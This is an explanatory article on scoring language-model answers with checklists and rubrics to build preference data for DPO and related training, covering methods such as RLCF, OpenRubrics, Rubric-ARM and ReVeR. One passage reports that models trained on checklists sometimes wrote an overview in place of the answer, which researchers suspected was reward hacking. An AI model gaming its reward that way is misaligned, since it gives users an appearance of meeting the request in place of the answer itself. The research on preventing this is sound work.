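# Judging model outputs with checklists and rubrics to build preference training data

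## What are checklist and rubric judging, and what is preference training?

In checklist and rubric judging, a person or another model scores a language model's output against a written list of criteria. Preference training is a stage of building a language model in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same instruction, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce answers like the better ones. At first, people marked whichever answer they preferred. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used written criteria to choose the better answer, and have used models to do much of the scoring.

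### One instruction, two answers

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, includes a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers. Five reviews must be positive and five negative, each must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must come at the end. Suppose a model writes two answers. Answer A is lively and sounds like ten different guests, but one review has two sentences and the summary has three. Answer B is dull but meets every requirement.

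Someone who judges by overall impression might well pick A. Someone who grades a few qualities from 1 to 5 might end up with a tie, giving A a 5 for writing and a 3 for following the instruction, and B a 3 and a 5. Qin and colleagues instead split the instruction into eight yes/no questions, and B wins on those.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Are there hotel reviews? | yes | yes |
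| Are there exactly ten, from ten customers? | yes | yes |
| Is every review one sentence long? | no | yes |
| Are five positive and five negative? | yes | yes |
| Does each start with "CUSTOMER" and a number? | yes | yes |
| Does a summary follow? | yes | yes |
| Is the summary two sentences long? | no | yes |
| Does it capture the overall sentiment and main points? | yes | yes |

A single two-sentence review is enough for a "no" on the third question. Each answer's score is the share of questions that get a "yes", which is 6/8, or 0.75, for A and 1 for B. So A can win, lose or draw against B, depending on the comparison method.

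The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the three forms holistic, analytic and atomic. A holistic judgement is a single overall judgement. The analytic form scores several qualities separately, and the atomic form reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The line between the last two is not always clear. For example, the eighth question in the table takes a yes or a no, but answering it still requires a fair amount of judgement.

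A criterion is one stated requirement or quality. A rubric is any explicit set of criteria for scoring answers, with or without weights and graded levels. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are answered yes or no, and it is often specific to one instruction. A rater is a person who scores answers, and a judge is a language model that does the same work. A verdict is the judge's decision or score on one criterion for one answer. A checking program, such as a few lines of code that count sentences, can test some criteria without a rater or judge.

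Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general case as a weighted sum. For an instruction $x$ with criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. In the hotel example every weight is 1/8 and every score is 0 or 1.

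### How a pair of answers trains a model

Developers could instead train a model to imitate expert-written answers, but relative judgements are often easier to collect, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better. Comparisons also don't require workers to share a scale. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) caution in *Constitutional AI* that absolute harmfulness scores may be poorly calibrated, since one worker's 2 out of 4 may be another's 3.

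The older route from pairs to a trained model has two steps. First, developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score. They usually assume that the probability of people preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability near 1. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

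In the second step, online reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training) writes new answers, and their scores are used to update it. GRPO is now the usual algorithm when the scores come from a rubric. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, partly because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, replaces both steps with one. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that earns the most reward after paying the penalty is

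$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the instruction, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, with no separate reward model in it:

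$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \quad \text{where} \quad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; together they make a preference pair. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ controls how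 far the policy may drift from the reference. Each pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and the push is stronger the more wrongly the policy currently ranks the two.

Before training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626.

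The DPO formula uses only the order of the two answers, not their scores. An answer that won on one criterion out of eight therefore counts as much as one that won on all eight. If the judge got the order wrong, the pair trains the policy in the wrong direction. Developers can still use the margin, the difference in score between the two answers, when they decide which pairs to keep.

### How written criteria reached preference training

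Teachers used the word "rubric" before language model researchers did. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, give the common definition of a rubric as a document that lists what counts in an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor. By this definition, the table of hotel questions is not a rubric because it has no levels, but language model researchers use the word more loosely. The studies they reviewed tended to find that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but Reddy and Andrade also called for more attention to validity, or whether a rubric measures what it should. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, observed that the evidence in favour of rubrics had grown steadily, as had the criticism.

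*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) describes how DeepMind used 23 short written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", to train Sparrow, a dialogue model that answers questions with evidence from the web. Each rater saw one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. The rule judgements trained one reward model, the choices between replies trained others, and all of them were used in reinforcement learning. Sparrow added separate questions about each rule to the usual comparisons between replies, but people still did all the rating.

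Constitutional AI, from Anthropic that December, replaced human raters with a model for harmlessness comparisons. For each pair of answers to a harmful request, Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 written principles at random and had a model pick the answer that fitted it better. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. One motive was legibility, since anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of private preference labels and work out what they add up to. The comparisons stayed close to the holistic form, because a typical principle has the model choose the answer that is less harmful and more like what a wise and friendly person would give.

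In October 2023, *UltraFeedback* brought the analytic form to a large scale. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score four answers to each of about 64,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. They split the judgement this way to make it less ambiguous and easier for the judge. The scores cover general conversation, not just harm, and are easy to convert into preference pairs. However, the four qualities are the same for every instruction, whether the user wants hotel reviews or a proof.

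Criteria specific to a single instruction came into use in 2024, for testing. Experts wrote the 2,250 yes/no questions for InFoBench's 500 instructions, and a second expert checked each set, which is slow. In TICK, a method Cook and colleagues introduced the same year, a language model writes the checklist from the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) write in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* that TICK showed such checklists can help strong models while they are answering, without further training.

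Their own July 2025 paper applied the idea to training and called the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). A large model writes a checklist for each instruction and, with the help of checking programs, scores two of the policy's answers on every criterion. The answer with the higher weighted score is marked as chosen, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The pairs are fixed before training begins, so RLCF involves no online reinforcement learning despite its name. Its new contribution was a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real users. Written criteria had already been used as a reward. Shan and Shao credit Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method by Mu and colleagues, with using composable rules that way for safety.

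### The hope and the worry

Researchers use checklists and rubrics in the hope that specific questions are easier to answer reliably than "which is better?". Early studies of human judges give this some support. Qin and colleagues had three experts assess answers to 50 instructions twice, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions, and measured how much the experts agreed on which of two models had done better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.284 with the single scores and 0.532 with the questions. Using a similar measure, Glaese and colleagues found agreement of 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke one general rule against harmful statements.

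The support is weaker for models. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's four separate scores and another on its single overall score. The first predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%, and most of that small difference came from one of the four test sets. Splitting the score may not have caused the difference, because GPT-4 also saw all four answers side by side only when it gave the separate scores. Agreement between judges is of limited value in any case, since three people counting sentences will agree on the count whether or not it matters to the user.

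A list can omit something that matters. Glaese and colleagues found that at least 19 of 566 dialogues in which raters were probing for harm in general contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. InFoBench leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness, as its makers acknowledge. Viswanathan and colleagues likewise object that fixed lists assume one set of criteria can be comprehensive, and they propose instruction-specific checklists instead. They define a checklist so that an answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a "yes" on every item, which requires the list to be complete.

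A missing criterion can do more harm in preference training than in a test, where it only leaves a quality unmeasured. None of the eight hotel questions covers whether the reviews are good to read, so the dreary Answer B becomes the chosen answer and the lively Answer A the rejected one. DPO then makes the whole text of B more likely, including its dreary style.

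## Where do the criteria come from?

The omissions in a list of criteria depend on who wrote it and what information they had. Experts wrote the hotel questions by hand. A language model wrote RLCF's checklists after reading several sample answers to each instruction. Other developers give the model only the instruction, show it two answers and tell it which was preferred, or train it to write criteria that lead a judge to the preferred answer.

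### What makes a criterion good

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues look for four qualities in a checklist. Each criterion should be atomic, covering one aspect of the answer; objective enough to check without much interpretation; and natural, by which they mean that the instruction entails it. The list as a whole should be comprehensive. They want criteria that are easy to check partly because, in reinforcement learning, undeserved rewards often do more harm than missed rewards.

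Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, show how to repair the criterion "The response must use a professional tone." Judges can disagree about what counts as professional, so the repaired version asks for "an objective, analytical tone" and gives examples of what to avoid, such as "I", "my" and exclamation marks. A judge can check the text for these. But making a criterion more objective can also make it less faithful to what the user asked for. A job application, for example, is professional and full of "I".

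Liu and Wang also tell the model that writes their criteria to test each one in five ways. A competent evaluator should be able to derive the criterion from the instruction or the type of task. Several quite different good answers should be able to meet it, and it should stay useful for answers that nobody has written yet. It should capture a real way of succeeding or failing, and no other criterion should already cover it.

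### Criteria written by experts

According to *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, and gave each criterion a whole number of points. The points are positive for good behaviour, such as safe advice on how urgently to seek care, and negative for failures, such as overlooking a warning sign.

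In RubricBench, a 2026 benchmark, experts write criteria from the instruction alone. One instruction reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings." The experts noticed that the user gave no interest rate, and one of their criteria is "Does the response actively request missing information needed for accurate calculation?" But three of their four criteria concern pointing out or asking for the missing information, so an answer that simply asks for the rate probably meets all three.

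Criteria this specific seem to help a judge. Dhole and Agichtein gave several of Alibaba's open Qwen models a physician's answer and a bad answer to the same question. The models picked out the physician's answer more accurately with criteria written for that conversation than with 37 criteria shared across many conversations, five broad ones such as accuracy and completeness, or none. Good and bad answers often both satisfied the broader criteria, which led to ties. The test's design favored specific criteria, however, because a model had produced each bad answer by following criteria from unrelated conversations.

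The obstacle is labour. InFoBench's experts wrote 4.5 questions per instruction, and at that rate RLCF's 130,000 instructions would need 585,000.

### Criteria from the instruction alone

The cheapest way to replace an expert is to give a model the instruction and ask for a list of criteria in a single prompt. TICK works this way, and Viswanathan and colleagues call it the direct method. Dhole and Agichtein tell the model that it is a physician writing criteria for a health assistant. They ask for desirable behaviours and failures, with points for each, based only on the conversation and on what matters clinically. The resulting lists were a poor match for physicians' own lists, but the match improved when the prompt included physicians' criteria for 20 similar conversations.

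Many criteria of this kind restate part of the instruction, and even these can misstate it. One RubricBench user wants a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Liu and Wang's generator, a model trained to write criteria from the instruction, produced "The response contains at least 15 occurrences of the lowercase letter 'p'." The user never mentioned lowercase. The added word made no difference in this case, but an answer could have failed for using capital Ps.

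### Criteria from sampled answers

Viswanathan and colleagues worried that direct checklists would mostly repeat the instruction. Their candidate-based method instead defines a requirement as anything whose absence makes an answer fail. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, producing answers that range from poor to fairly good. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads these answers, writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, and weights each criterion from 0 to 100 by importance.

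For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist covers whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). A question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command at a fire has five criteria, including explaining the effect (weight 100) and being concise (weight 75).

Every checklist then receives a universal criterion with a weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to suit the context in tone. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because, in early experiments, models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, which they suspected was reward hacking. The criterion breaks their own rule about atomic criteria, since an answer can be direct and still have the wrong tone. Its influence also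 varies with the length of the list. It makes up 36% of the points for the "dense" sentence (100 of 275), but only 19% for the dyspraxia question.

They used this method to build WildChecklists, the dataset behind RLCF. Its instructions come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

To compare the two methods, the researchers wrote direct and candidate-based checklists for all 500 InFoBench instructions. GPT-4o graded the checklists on the four qualities without being shown which method had produced them, and then chose the better one overall. They repeated the grading by hand on the first 50 instructions from InFoBench's easy set.

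| Quality (%) | Automatic: direct | Automatic: candidate-based | Manual: direct | Manual: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Objectivity | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 69.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Atomicity | 98.6 | 99.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Preferred overall | 40.6 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

In both the manual and automatic gradings, the candidate-based lists score higher than the direct ones overall and on objectivity and atomicity, but slightly lower on naturalness. The gradings differ on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues write that the trends agree. On that measure, the candidate-based lists score 8 points higher in the manual grading and 4.4 points lower in the automatic one. The easy instructions may explain the difference, or GPT-4o may apply a different standard from the human graders. It certainly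 seems to do so for atomicity, where it found almost no faults in direct checklists that people scored at 68.

The manual sample is also small, at 50 instructions. The preference of 56% to 38% is 28 instructions to 19, and two equally good methods would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time. The automatic preference, 256 to 203, is much less likely to arise by chance. The evidence that candidate-based checklists are better is therefore fairly good, and they also trained better models on most measures. The evidence that they are more complete is weak.

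### Criteria from preferences

Sampled answers show how a response can fail, but not which failures people mind. Preference pairs show some of this. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an instruction with a preferred and a rejected answer, labelled as such, and asks what separates them. The model writes two kinds of criteria: hard rules, which are explicit requirements of the instruction, and principles, which are implicit qualities such as sound reasoning.

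Liu and colleagues then give the model the instruction and answers again, along with the criteria it wrote, and ask which answer is better. They keep the criteria only if the model picks the preferred answer. This removes criteria that favor the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the remaining criteria helped, since the model might have picked the preferred answer without them.

A smaller generator was then trained on the surviving lists. For an instruction to describe a vivid and unique character in fewer than two paragraphs, one of its hard rules is "The response is written in fewer than two paragraphs." This rule decides the comparison because the more colourful answer is too long. Four of the seven criteria reward vividness or originality in slightly different words, so a weighted sum would count much the same quality four times.

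Criteria of this kind also explain whatever preference they are derived from. Many of the labels come from models, although Liu and colleagues call them human. The UltraFeedback pairs are based on GPT-4's scores, and two reward models ranked the answers to the science and medical questions. If a reward model preferred an answer for its length, the criteria writer would have to find a more acceptable reason for the choice.

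In *Auto-Rubric*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) also start from preference pairs, but they want a short list of criteria that works for every instruction. A model proposes criteria for one pair, and a judge uses them to try to pick the preferred answer. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, for up to ten rounds. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the judge picked the preferred answer for 86% of pairs with the first drafts and 96% by the last round.

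The next step reduces this pile to a small, varied set. Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. They then look for the set $R$ with the highest coding rate,

$$C(E_R, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\!\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E_R^{\top} E_R\Big),$$

where the columns of the matrix $E_R$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that controls how finely the measure separates meanings. The determinant grows as the vectors spread apart. Take two vectors of length 1 and set $\varepsilon^2 = 1/2$. If the criteria mean the same thing, the coding rate is $\frac{1}{2}\log 3$, about 0.55. If their vectors are at right angles, it is $\frac{1}{2}\log 4$, about 0.69. Checking every possible set would take far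 too long, so the algorithm adds whichever criterion raises the rate most, one at a time, and stops when the gains become negligible.

On HelpSteer3, the process stopped after 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the data. A model then grouped the selected criteria into five themes, with tips under each. One theme is "Prioritize clarity, conciseness, and structured organization to enhance readability and directness." This is close to the fixed, general qualities that instruction-specific checklists were supposed to improve on. Used alone, the clarity theme favoured one answer over the other in 98% of test pairs, and its choice was right in 65% of those.

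The tips, by contrast, can be too specific. One concerns character motivations in the video game *Undertale*, and another a horror creature with a rhombus tail. Yet when Xie and colleagues removed the tips, accuracy on RewardBench2, which tests whether a judge picks the better answer, fell from 82.3% to 80.8%. Perhaps the tips help as examples even when their subject is irrelevant.

Both OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric use a judge to filter or revise criteria, but neither trains the writer and the judge on each other's results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, do, with a system called Rubric-ARM. Its generator $G$ writes a rubric $R$ from the instruction $x$, and its judge $J$ uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Training aims for

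$$\max_{G,\,J}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o = o^{*}]\big], \qquad R \sim G(x), \quad o \sim J(x, y_1, y_2, R),$$

where $o$ is the judge's choice, $o^*$ is the labelled preference, and the bracketed term is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't.

The rubric generator and the judge first learn by imitating synthetic rubrics and judgements. Xu and colleagues then keep the generator fixed and train the judge to choose correctly using the generator's rubrics. Next, they keep the judge fixed and reward the generator for rubrics that lead to correct choices, and they alternate between these two phases. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because a weak judge produces noisy rewards for the generator.

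A sample hard rule is "The response must directly address whether a thumb war constitutes violence." The user's message opens with a long sentence about armed conflict, and the rejected answer discusses that instead of thumb wars. This criterion is useful and faithful to the question. But the generator's reward depends only on whether the judge picks the right answer, so an invented criterion gets the same reward if it happens to favour the preferred answer.

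### Should the writer see the answers?

In preference training, it helps to show some answers to whoever writes the criteria. A criterion that both answers in a pair meet adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which one becomes the chosen answer. The easiest way to find criteria that separate answers is to look at how the answers differ.

Liu and Wang, who also worked on OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, argue that this ties the criteria to the answers that happened to be in the sample. If every sampled answer to the hotel request contains exactly ten reviews, the writer has little reason to include the number of reviews as a criterion, and a later answer with nine could get full marks. Similarly, if every sampled summary has three sentences when two are required, comparing the preferred and rejected answers won't reveal that requirement.

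The second problem affects RLCF less than OpenRubrics. RLCF's writer looks for every way the answers could fail, including any failure it notices that they all share. RLCF's samples also come from the same Qwen2.5 family as the model it trains, so they probably resemble the answers the checklists will score. That resemblance could weaken if another developer reused WildChecklists for a very different model, or as training changes the policy. Some methods keep up with a changing policy by writing new criteria from its answers during training.

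Liu and Wang have another objection to training a generator on such lists. If the original writer arrived at its criteria by comparing two answers, a generator that receives only the instruction can't reproduce that reasoning and can only learn which criteria such comparisons tend to produce.

Their own system, ReVeR, came out in October 2026 and writes criteria from the instruction alone. A large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first works out what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how an answer could look relevant and still fail. It then writes hard rules and principles. In separate sessions, the same model scores the preferred and rejected answers against that list. Liu and Wang use the preference label only after scoring, keeping the example if the preferred answer scored higher and discarding it otherwise. They call this label-blind because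 neither the label nor any answer can influence the wording of a criterion.

Of 41,388 preference pairs, 30,310 (73%) passed. Among the failures, the rejected answer scored higher in 74%, the answers tied in 20%, and the output was invalid in 6%. A small generator was then trained on the lists from the pairs that passed, which had an average of 4.9 criteria per list.

The labels can't change a list, but they still shape the data by determining which lists are kept. When a list's scores disagree with the label, the criteria, the scoring or the label itself could be wrong. OpenRubrics also filters by label, and ReVeR differs from it in what the writer gets to read.

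The evidence does not clearly favour either side. ReVeR's criteria match expert criteria better than those from the OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM generators, but the experts in that comparison also worked from the instruction alone, and the systems differ in their underlying models and training data. RLCF's comparison controlled for more differences and favoured showing answers. However, its direct method simply asked for a checklist, without ReVeR's task analysis or five tests.

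The savings question shows how both kinds of list can go wrong. Rubric-ARM's generator required the answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user had mentioned no annual amount. Its judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% interest and gave a figure. ReVeR's list accepted either a request for the missing details or a stated assumption, and required any arithmetic to be correct. Like the experts, ReVeR preferred the answer that asked for the interest rate, but largely because the other answer gave about $337,000 when the correct figure was about $291,000. With the correct figure, that other answer would have passed both of ReVeR's hard rules but still broken the experts' rule against calculating without the interest rate.

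## How does a judge turn criteria into a score?

A judge can apply the same list of criteria in several ways. Suppose the instruction is to write an email of at most 80 words that declines a meeting and proposes another day. The checklist might ask whether the email declines the meeting (weight 100), names another day (90), stays within 80 words (80) and is polite (50). The judge could answer these questions together or one at a time, answer each with a yes or no or with a grade, and do this once or many times. It could count the words by reading or by running code, and it could look at one email or compare two. These choices affect how much computation the judging takes, and some of them change which email wins.

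RLCF's judge takes one criterion per call, gives it a score from 0 to 100, and does this 25 times. An answer's total is the weighted sum of its scores $s_k$, divided by the total weight:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}.$$

### One criterion per call or the whole list

In *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, the judge receives an answer and a single criterion and returns pass or fail. A task has 15 criteria, so each answer takes 15 calls, which run in parallel. The judge never sees the other criteria, so it can't excuse a failure on one because of a success on another. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges, found that checking one criterion at a time is more reliable than giving the judge the whole checklist in one pass, probably because judges overlook criteria or let them interfere with one another when they check several together.

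*RubricEval* also warns that separate calls are much slower and more expensive, though the cost may rise less than the number of calls does. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive judges both ways on the same answers. One call per criterion cost about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as one call for the whole rubric, and up to 2.4 times as much without prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has already processed. This is probably because the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way, so separate calls mainly make it reread the same text.

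The same study tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They handle a whole rubric in one request. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons with them.

### Yes or no, or a score from 0 to 100

RLCF phrases its criteria as yes/no questions, but its judge answers with a number from 0 to 100. The prompt describes five levels. A score of 100 means an optimal answer, 75 an acceptable one with room for small improvements, and 50 a usable one with notable flaws. An answer gets 25 if it shows awareness of the requirement but carries it out badly, and 0 if it contains a critical error. The judge may also use any number in between.

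The prompt is somewhat inconsistent about what these numbers measure. Its opening covers how well the answer addresses the instruction, including relevance and tone, but its ending restricts the judge to a single question. The judge's general impression of the answer may therefore affect the score for every criterion.

A yes/no verdict is simpler, but it produces ties, and a developer can't use a tie to decide which answer to mark as chosen. With eight equally weighted questions, as in the hotel example, only nine scores are possible, and two decent answers will often both get full marks. Unequal weights don't help when the answers get the same verdict on every question. In *Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), yes/no scoring produced ties in 140 of 488 pairs from InFoBench (29%) and 115 of 444 from IFBench, another test of instruction-following (26%).

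Jiang and colleagues break ties by using the probabilities behind the verdict. Before a judge writes "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each word. Rubric-ARROW replaces the yes/no score with the difference,

$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}},$$

and takes the weighted average as before. Suppose two emails get "true" on all four criteria, with equal probabilities on every criterion except politeness. If "true" has a probability of 0.95 there for one email and 0.65 for the other, and "false" takes the rest, the differences are 0.90 and 0.30, so the first email wins. But these numbers measure how sure the judge is that an email is polite, which is not quite the same as how polite it is. A plain email that is obviously polite enough could score as high as a gracious one.

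On InFoBench, the probabilities resolved 98 of the 140 ties correctly and preserved 305 of the 312 decisions that were already right. Jiang and colleagues compare this with random numbers, which resolved 63 ties correctly but preserved only 160 of the right decisions. This control is easy to beat because random numbers also change decisions on pairs that were not tied. A fairer control would keep the yes/no decisions and toss a coin for the ties. Compared with that, the probabilities clearly help on InFoBench, with 408 pairs right against about 382, but make almost no difference on IFBench, with 315 against about 313.

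Graded scores can also separate answers if the judge uses the whole scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric judging, offer a limited set of described levels instead of continuous scores. They cite earlier evidence that models asked for a direct score can keep giving the same number, such as 3 out of 5. By contrast, ReVeR's judge, which Liu and Wang trained for the task, used more than 90 different values between 0 and 100.

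Scales with more levels are harder to score exactly. In Autorubric's test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On four graded qualities, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Because the test had only one yes/no criterion, it is unclear whether the difference came from the format or the subject.

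### One score or the average of many

A judge's output is partly random, so it may give the same email 70 for politeness once and 85 the next time. RLCF reduces this randomness by averaging 25 scores for each criterion. Suppose single scores vary normally around their average with a standard deviation of 10, and one answer deserves 5 points more than another. One score per answer would put the two in the wrong order 36% of the time. Averages of five would do so 21% of the time, and averages of 25 only 4%.

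The method scores each answer 25 times per criterion. With two answers to each of 130,000 instructions, that makes 6.5 million scores for a single criterion, and a checklist has several. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues report how long the scoring took on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

| Scores per criterion | Hours |
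|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Collecting 25 scores instead of 3 takes less than three times as long, even though it produces more than eight times as many scores. The software can probably process the instruction and answer once for all the repetitions, so the judge only has to write a number for each one. The increase in time is uneven, since going from 5 scores to 10 added 32 hours, while going from 10 to 25 added only 20. Even the fastest setting took far longer than training, which needed about 3 hours per model on the same kind of machine.

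Models trained with fewer scores did about as well on InFoBench and on IFEval, a test of instructions that code can check. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to an instruction level by level, their gains were less consistent. The losses were largest for constraints on the content of the answer and the situation it describes, which tend to require more interpretation. Five scores therefore seem to provide much of the benefit while taking 43% as long.

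Evidence from other judges is mixed. When Liu and Wang had ReVeR judge each answer five times and compared the averages, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 68.1% to 73.5% across eleven tests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments with Autorubric, combining repeated judgements from the same model raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2 to 4. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be noise. They also measured how often the judge chose the exact label, whereas Liu and Wang measured how often it ranked a pair correctly. Averaging can improve a ranking by breaking ties, but repetition doesn't correct a label that the judge usually gets wrong.

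A developer can sometimes get an average without sampling. *RubriX* (2026) describes how G-Eval, a 2023 method, weights each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s \, p(s).$$

If the judge writes only a score, weighting each possible score by its probability gives the number that the average of many samples approaches. This method requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also captures less of the variation between samples when the judge reasons before scoring, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the judge happened to write.

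### Reading the answer or running a program

Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and counting often causes such mistakes. Suppose three emails answer the invented instruction. A and C stay within the 80-word limit, but B exceeds it. A judge that only reads the emails might score them as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the meeting | 100 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
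| Names another day | 90 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| At most 80 words | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Polite | 50 | 90 | 95 | 85 |
| **Weighted average** | | **84.1** | **88.8** | **64.2** |

B wins, partly because the judge gave the only email that broke the word limit a higher length score than A. Under RLCF, a program would count the words as well. It would return 100 for A and C and 0 for B, and RLCF would average each result with the judge's length score. The length scores then become 80 for A, 35 for B and 90 for C. A's new total is

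$$\frac{100 \cdot 95 + 90 \cdot 90 + 80 \cdot 80 + 50 \cdot 90}{100 + 90 + 80 + 50} = \frac{28{,}500}{320} \approx 89.1.$$

B falls to 80.0 and C rises to 66.7. A now wins, as it should.

A model writes RLCF's programs, and its prompt encourages it to write few. The prompt limits code to matters of syntax and format that a simple function can check exactly. It also tells the model that a reliable human expert will handle the rest, although the judge actually does. One example in the prompt asks whether a text contains any Arabic, and the sample program looks for Arabic characters. Another asks whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, and the sample response declines to write code because a plan can describe exams in many ways.

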